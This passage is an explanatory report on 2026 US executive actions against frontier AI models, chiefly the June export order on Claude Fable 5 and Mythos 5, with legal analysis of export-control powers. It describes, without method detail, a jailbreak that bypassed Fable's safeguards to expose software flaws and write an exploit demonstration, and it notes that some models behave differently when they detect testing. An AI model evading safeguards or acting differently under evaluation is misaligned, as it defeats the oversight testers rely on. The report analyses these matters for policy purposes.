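# Executive orders and directives on AI models: designs for public criteria, technical review and stated reasons

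## What executive action on AI models is and how it can be judged

An executive action on an AI model is a decision by a president, minister or government agency to restrict the model, delay it or set conditions on it, under powers the government already holds. No legislature votes on it. The term covers formal orders, letters to a single company, and requests that a company can refuse only by risking an order.

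The United States government took several such actions in the first half of 2026. In February, the Trump administration barred federal agencies from using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On June 2, the President signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By the end of June, White House offices had also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back its next model.

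### Models, safeguards and the agencies that test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. PBS counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" that build such systems. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model. Developers who keep the weights on their own servers sell access over the internet. They can monitor traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, and switch the model off if a government tells them to. A developer who publishes the weights loses these controls, and no government order can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model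 would delay the free circulation of a comparable one by only months.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described three layers of safeguards in the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how the model behaves, software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that customers agree to. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past such safeguards, either for a few tasks (a narrow jailbreak) or broadly (a universal jailbreak).

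No developer has safeguards that always hold. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic has an interest in people accepting this view, but the *International AI Safety Report* also gives evidence for it. In tests, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. An official therefore learns very little from the fact that a jailbreak exists, and needs to know how much it unlocks and for whom.

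Testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, for instance by having it try to find and exploit flaws in software. The results show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Finding a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one.

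Four public bodies recur in these disputes:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models, mostly under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and its director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.
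- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body, and it helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### The forms, by how far they bind

An agency rule binds everyone it covers. The agency publishes the text and normally invites comments before the rule takes effect, but an interim final rule takes effect before the comments come in. Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the department used an interim final rule in November 2026 to tighten its controls on AI chips.

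A directive to a single company can have the same legal force. In the United States, the Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for such licences. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these departments do not have to sign off on the letter that creates the requirement. At the same hearing, the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies, when it used to rely on open rules that apply equally to everyone.

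A procurement ban binds the government's own buyers. A narrow ban is hard to object to, since any customer may stop buying. The February measures went much further. The President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, but it told the courts that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

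An executive order binds officials. It affects companies indirectly, by changing how those officials apply the law, and it usually has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). No statute defines the term "executive order". Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if the President can trace it to the Constitution or to a power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. President Trump, on his first day back in office, rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests. Some orders take effect immediately, while others are "plans to make plans", in the phrase of Good Authority, a political science site. The part of Executive Order 14409 that deals with model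 releases is of the second kind, because it gave agencies 60 days to design a review.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, makes the review voluntary and rules out treating it as a mandatory licence. In practice, a company still has to consider what happens if it stays out. Lawyers at the firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expected that taking part might become an industry norm and that the government's benchmarks might be included in purchasing standards. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway.

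An informal request has the least legal force of any form of executive action and leaves the smallest written record. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The public learned from an unnamed source that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, but OpenAI complied. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed a binding directive on Anthropic.

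An action's practical effect can therefore differ from its legal force. Its form also determines how much an outsider can examine later. A rule leaves a published text and a file of comments, a letter leaves at least its own text, and a request made on a call may leave only the participants' memories.

### Existing powers and statutes written for AI

Officials who act under an existing statute have to fit the problem to words that Congress wrote for something else. Export law deals with foreigners, so the June directive barred foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everybody. If the worry was that a jailbreak would help hackers, the directive was too wide because it led to American customers losing access, and too narrow because its terms did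 not cover American hackers.

The procurement ban raised a similar problem of fit. Congress wrote the supply-chain statutes with spying and sabotage in mind, but Anthropic had openly refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The two courts that heard the dispute, under two parallel statutes, reached opposite results. In August the California court held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court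 to rehear the case.

A legislature can settle such questions beforehand by writing a statute that defines which AI models it covers, names the body that decides, and fixes the standard of proof and the route of appeal. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Congress had only bills and discussion drafts in July, when the Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report describes a federal approach that rests largely on voluntary testing and on agencies' existing powers. But a statute takes a long time to pass and about as long to amend.

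### Three tests

Few people in this debate deny that a government may sometimes stop a model. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by a group of security researchers who petitioned against the June directive, accepts that states have a right to regulate and asks for a more grounded and transparent process. The disagreement is mostly about how officials decide, which can be judged by three tests: whether the government published its criteria before it acted, whether people competent to check the evidence did so, and whether officials stated their reasons in writing.

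Published criteria make executive action more predictable. Developers who know the criteria can plan releases around them, and the hospitals and banks that build on the models can plan too. The pre-release review does badly by this standard. The White House finalised its framework in August and had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

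Publishing the criteria makes them easier to game. If the threshold is a score on a known set of tasks, a developer can tune a model to score just under it, and an attacker learns which abilities the government fears most. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the standard secret. The government can publish the standard without the questions, just as an examination board publishes a syllabus without handing out the exam paper.

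Competent review is meant to catch factual errors, such as one in the government's risk assessment for the procurement ban. The assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after the military had installed them. By August the government had backed away from this claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that no such access exists. An engineer who knew the system could presumably have pointed this out in February.

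Review before a release delays the developer and anyone who wants the model. President Trump put off signing Executive Order 14409 because he feared that an earlier draft would get in the way of the American lead over China, and the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. His former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the later restrictions on the same ground, in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Review before a restriction leaves the public exposed for longer if the danger turns out to be real. Reviewers also need to see information that companies guard closely, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a federal store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers.

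Written reasons make favouritism and retaliation harder to hide, because an outsider can check whether the same reasoning would have applied to a competitor. The record behind the procurement measures, which the California court called "slim", was one four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. With the backdoor claim gone, the only reason specific to Anthropic was that the government could not "trust" a company that criticised it in the press, and the court found unlawful retaliation. When the government doesn't give reasons, people guess at them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials are picking favourites.

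Publishing reasons can reveal secrets, though. A precise account of why a jailbreak is dangerous may come close to instructions for it, and a reference to intelligence may expose the source. Officials who expect a lawsuit may also write so defensively that the document explains nothing.

### The case for discretion

All three tests slow a government down, and in some situations that would be a serious mistake. A popular model reaches hundreds of millions of people. If a tester finds that it will guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, a public comment period would be an unreasonable delay. The decisive evidence may be an intercepted message that no official can publish. Models also change faster than rules do, so criteria written in January can describe the wrong danger by summer. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

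Some judges have been receptive to this. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In the court's September ruling, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

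The need for speed justifies acting before explaining in the first days of an emergency, but it does little to justify silence a month later, and officials still have to show that there was an emergency. The California court found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse denying Anthropic a hearing before the ban. Secret evidence is a reason to limit the review to people with security clearances, who can still disagree with the officials who gathered it. The pace of change is the hardest objection to answer, since even well-drafted criteria will become outdated. It is strongest as an argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, and much weaker against having an agency publish them and revise them every few months.

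## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the order of June 12 was the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. When Just Security examined the order, the government had not published its text, the reason for it or its legal basis. Outsiders know about it from copies of letters that reporters obtained, from Anthropic's posts, and from officials and company insiders who mostly spoke anonymously. These sources agree fairly well on the sequence of events but hardly at all on how dangerous the situation was.

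### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and heard no objection. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

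Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 that week. They bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers could use it to attack the financial system.

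By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs the day. Senior officials met and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said that the request came around noon and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Amodei joined three calls with officials, including Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails, but he did not persuade them.

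Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Its text restricted only foreign access, but Lutnick seems to have understood that Anthropic would have to withdraw the models for everyone. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of a call that evening in which Amodei said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." By about 10 pm both models were offline for every user.

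### What the letter contained

Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to a foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement was to last "until further notice".

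Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second comes from a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers disagree about whether either power applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

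Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described it differently. Reuters wrote that Lutnick had acted because of the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, while Bloomberg wrote that he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be right if Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires but left out the facts behind it. This fits Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

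The licence requirement also reached far beyond the risk that Lutnick named. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for a fear of foreign military intelligence, but they call it unprecedented to use that fear to justify a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. Allies lost access too, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to reports that thezvi quotes. The ban even covered the UK AI Security Institute, one of Fable 5's testers. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

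### The two accounts

David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. His account is second-hand, because by then he only co-chaired an advisory council and was drawing on conversations with people inside and outside government. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the control "reluctantly" when he refused. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

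Anthropic described the order as a misunderstanding. On the evening of June 12, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor flaws that were already known.

**How serious was the jailbreak?** Sacks thought that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic later repeated the tasks on other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results hold, the jailbreak gave Chinese military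 intelligence no capability that it couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and it chose the tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, provides some support. She seems to have been the only outside expert to read the report on the jailbreak, and she told The Atlantic that she saw "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison 2026). Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, though Anthropic gave her the report.

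A defender of the order can reply that even a harmless demonstration matters, because a safeguard that fails on an easy task may also fail on a dangerous one. thezvi, who rejects this argument, compares it to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and so far eaten only flowers. The worry is reasonable in general, but the way Anthropic set up Fable's safeguards weakens it here. As a safety margin, the company set its classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests, to block many probably harmless ones too. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got past the classifiers only on requests within this margin. Officials could have checked this by trying the same technique on a task that only Mythos can do, but none of those who spoke to the press described such a test.

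**Did Anthropic refuse to act?** According to Fortune (2026), officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. One official told Axios that these talks began early on Friday. Anthropic's side says that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and that it had offered other senior leaders until he was free. Two of the officials blamed the delay on a wellness retreat, a claim the company calls "absolutely false".

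The models stayed online until the letter came. Even on Anthropic's timeline, that was more than four hours after the 1 pm call, and the company could have paused Fable 5 in that time. thezvi calls the government's case nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued. Fixing the flaw took longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier against it over roughly the next two weeks, so an instruction to fix or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in practice an instruction to withdraw it.

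The jailbreak explains an order against Fable 5 much better than one against Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable's guardrails is no reason to take away Mythos, which has fewer guardrails by design and is available only to chosen partners. An earlier dispute over who could use Mythos may explain why the order covered it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

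This would fit the letter's language about diversion to foreign intelligence services. The news site Semafor also reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. But Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access in the conversations about the Fable jailbreak. If diversion was the main worry, Anthropic spent June 12 responding to a different concern.

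Accounts differ on how the government learned of the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned it on a call that White House officials had scheduled about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

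Sacks denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the order and writing that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out. But his remark is weak evidence that the order was retaliation, because Cai and Haslett do not place him among the officials on the calls. Officials were also willing to restrain one of Anthropic's competitors, as their request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 later that month shows.

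### From the order to its withdrawal

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, a later PYMNTS article, reports that the letter had more than 120 signatures and that the signers also wanted the government to commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. Defenders had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their systems and lost it overnight. Hardly anyone outside had read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how the order hurt defenders than of whether the jailbreak was harmless.

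Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington almost daily, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer has.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which legal powers he relied on, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what facts supported the finding about military intelligence. They also asked to see the technical evaluations and to know who had prepared them. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They wanted to know when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and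 whether the company had a chance to see the evidence and fix the problem. They asked what criteria applied to withdrawing the requirement, restoring public access and granting a licence, and who would decide. They also asked whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether a general control would go through open rulemaking. The members requested a response by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

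On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes press reports that the list included more than 100 US agencies and companies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

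Four days later, on June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, from June 12 (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, so the public was without it for 19 days. The organisations in the annex waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5 again. The "two-week" figure in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is approximate.

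Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of the House members' questions in July, when he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he said the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. This leaves the members' question about the 2018 act largely unanswered, because they had asked about the procedure for controlling an emerging technology and Kessler replied with the procedure for is-informed letters.

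Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department does that work and named CAISI. In S&P Global's account, he did not say whether CAISI had examined the Amazon report before Lutnick signed the letter. He was in a position to know something about it, since Cai and Haslett list him among the officials who joined some of the June 12 calls.

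### The case against the three tests

The government had published no criteria when Anthropic released the models, and existing official guidance suggested that remote access to them was not an export. Three advisory opinions on BIS's website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, said that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, according to Mayer Brown. Only after the shutdown did an unnamed official give a rough criterion, telling Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration and that other companies' models were below that level. The official was comparing the models' overall abilities, whereas Anthropic's defence compared only what the jailbreak had released. A published standard would have settled in advance which comparison to use.

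The government did a little better on technical review. If the White House official is right, people at the National Security Agency who were competent to judge Amazon's findings had about a day to review them before the order. Nobody has described what they tested, and Anthropic says officials never gave it the evidence in writing before the order took effect. The emergency does not fully excuse this. Anthropic says it had already checked the report against GPT-5.5 by the time it published its statement on June 12, so a first comparison with other models took only hours, and officials could have asked for one that afternoon.

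CAISI tested the safeguards before June 30. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new version and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old version supposedly justified the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and a company that has just got its product back has good reason to quote the most favorable part.

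Lutnick's letter of June 12 stated a legal conclusion. His letter of June 26 stated another, that safeguards were now adequate, but did not explain what had changed. He may have had to write the first letter in an afternoon, but the second followed two weeks of almost daily meetings, and by then he had time to add a page of explanation.

Lutnick gave more substantial grounds in the withdrawal letter of June 30. According to Baran, Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks proactively, to work with the government on release protocols for its current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. BIS had also updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

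Anthropic had also changed the product by adding a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This could have been the start of a standard, such as a required block rate for jailbreaks of a given severity, but neither side has presented it as one. Lutnick's grounds, as reported, are mostly one company's promises about its future conduct, so other developers cannot measure their own models against them.

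ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as writing on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" seems inconsistent with an executive order, signed four weeks earlier, that rules out mandatory licensing. Reddie (2026) had observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody had settled which risks justify intervention or how imperfect a safeguard can acceptably be, and withdrawing the export order did not settle either question. Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, though no agency is bound to use it. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could instead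 publish a control based on the technical parameters that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

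## The legal powers behind such orders and the procedure each requires

No US statute gives an official a general power to stop the release of an AI model. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a government approval system for models would need a new act of Congress. Without one, officials use powers that Congress granted for trade, sanctions or purchasing. The power they choose determines whether they have to warn the company, justify the decision or defend it before a judge. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the statute with the fewest steps, even if another fits better.

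### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares technology with foreign persons inside the United States. The department implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The two provisions that Lutnick cited in June, one from the regulations and one from the act, require very different procedures.

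The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), covers foreign military intelligence. BIS can apply it by is-informed letter without publishing the letter, hearing the company first or, according to Kessler, consulting other departments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China, for dealings with specific counterparties and often as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic had the usual form but was not limited to specific counterparties.

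Under the act's provision on emerging technologies, 50 USC 4817, agencies must identify a technology together before Commerce can restrict its export. The identification process must include public notice and a comment period, and the agencies must consider how controls would affect American research. The statute also allows interim controls, including by is-informed letter. Commerce has not shown that it ever put models like Fable 5 through the identification process. It could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on candidate technologies, including artificial intelligence, but that category is so broad that it hardly identifies a specific technology.

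Lutnick's letter combined the speed of the military intelligence rule with the breadth of the emerging technology provision, but neither gives him both. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, and restricting an emerging technology worldwide requires a public process that Commerce seems to have skipped.

A company has few ways to challenge an export control in court. 50 USC 4821 exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Commerce can therefore issue ordinary export rules without inviting comments, which makes the comment period in section 4817 a rare exception. A company also cannot ask a judge to set a control aside as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for overturning an agency's decision. It can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution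 or clearly exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The second argument rarely works. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit turned down Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that used it to challenge its blacklisting by Commerce.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export law applies only if something counts as an export. When a foreign customer asks Claude a question and gets an answer, the possible exports are the model's weights, access to the running model, and the answer itself.

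Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the actual technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, but not its customers, who never receive them. Commerce also had no ready-made category for weights in June. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had created one, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

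Lutnick's letter restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and their "release" to foreign persons. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model releases it. BIS said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling use of Fable a release is "a considerable stretch", because users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

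Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access does give away some of the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the danger, since it has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distillation.

The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of software that a computer runs and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to the source code that programmers wrote, though slowly and imperfectly. If the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat with Claude one.

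This comparison is good but has limits. The exemption for object code covers foreign persons inside the United States, but sending a copy of a program abroad is still an export. Distillation may also be much more practical than reverse engineering, though it takes a very large number of queries. A lawyer in Madrid who asks Claude for a contract summary learns practically nothing about how it works. The danger of distillation would therefore support a limit on bulk access much better than a ban on all access.

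Rozenshtein raises another possibility, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit that Claude writes for a foreign user might therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases it by sending the answer. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and did not mention their outputs or say which controlled items the outputs would help to build. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet amount to potential access at most.

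This seems to be the government's strongest theory, but it covers only a small share of what people do with the models. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. The government and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether the filters could.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. This is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and the vote shows only one chamber's view.

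Some lawyers nonetheless advised clients as if access were an export. Steptoe, a law firm, wrote that once something is under export control, providing it to a foreign national abroad is an export that needs a licence. That is true of a copy of the model, but the dispute is about whether providing access is also an export. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this reading would require a company with foreign staff to control their direct logins and every internal tool or autonomous agent that passes their requests to the model.

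Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible for Fable 5, since the public could use it. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Commerce could answer that Anthropic sold access to Fable but never published the software itself. But if customers never received the software, Commerce would have difficulty arguing that Anthropic exported it to them.

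Under the rules as they stood in June, Anthropic's argument looks stronger. BIS could probably improve its position by changing the rules. According to the Harvard essay, Congress appears to have accepted BIS's authority to define "export" to include deemed exports. A published rule covering remote access to models above some level of capability would have a much firmer legal basis than a letter written as if such a rule already existed.

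### The Legion LegalTech suit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its claims included one of the few arguments that section 4821 leaves open, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

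Legion had difficulty arguing that the government had harmed it, because the order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5. Legion lost access because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, and the government could blame Anthropic for that.

The case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, lost most of its practical point when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, leaving no order for the judge to vacate. Legion could have argued that the case was not moot because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. It is not clear how the suit ended, and the export question remains unsettled.

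A free speech challenge to such an order would also be uncertain. The main precedent, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish his encryption program. The district court treated his software as speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not extend this to object code, because object code gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher stress that the case is not binding. They expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but probably not its weights.

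### Emergency economic powers

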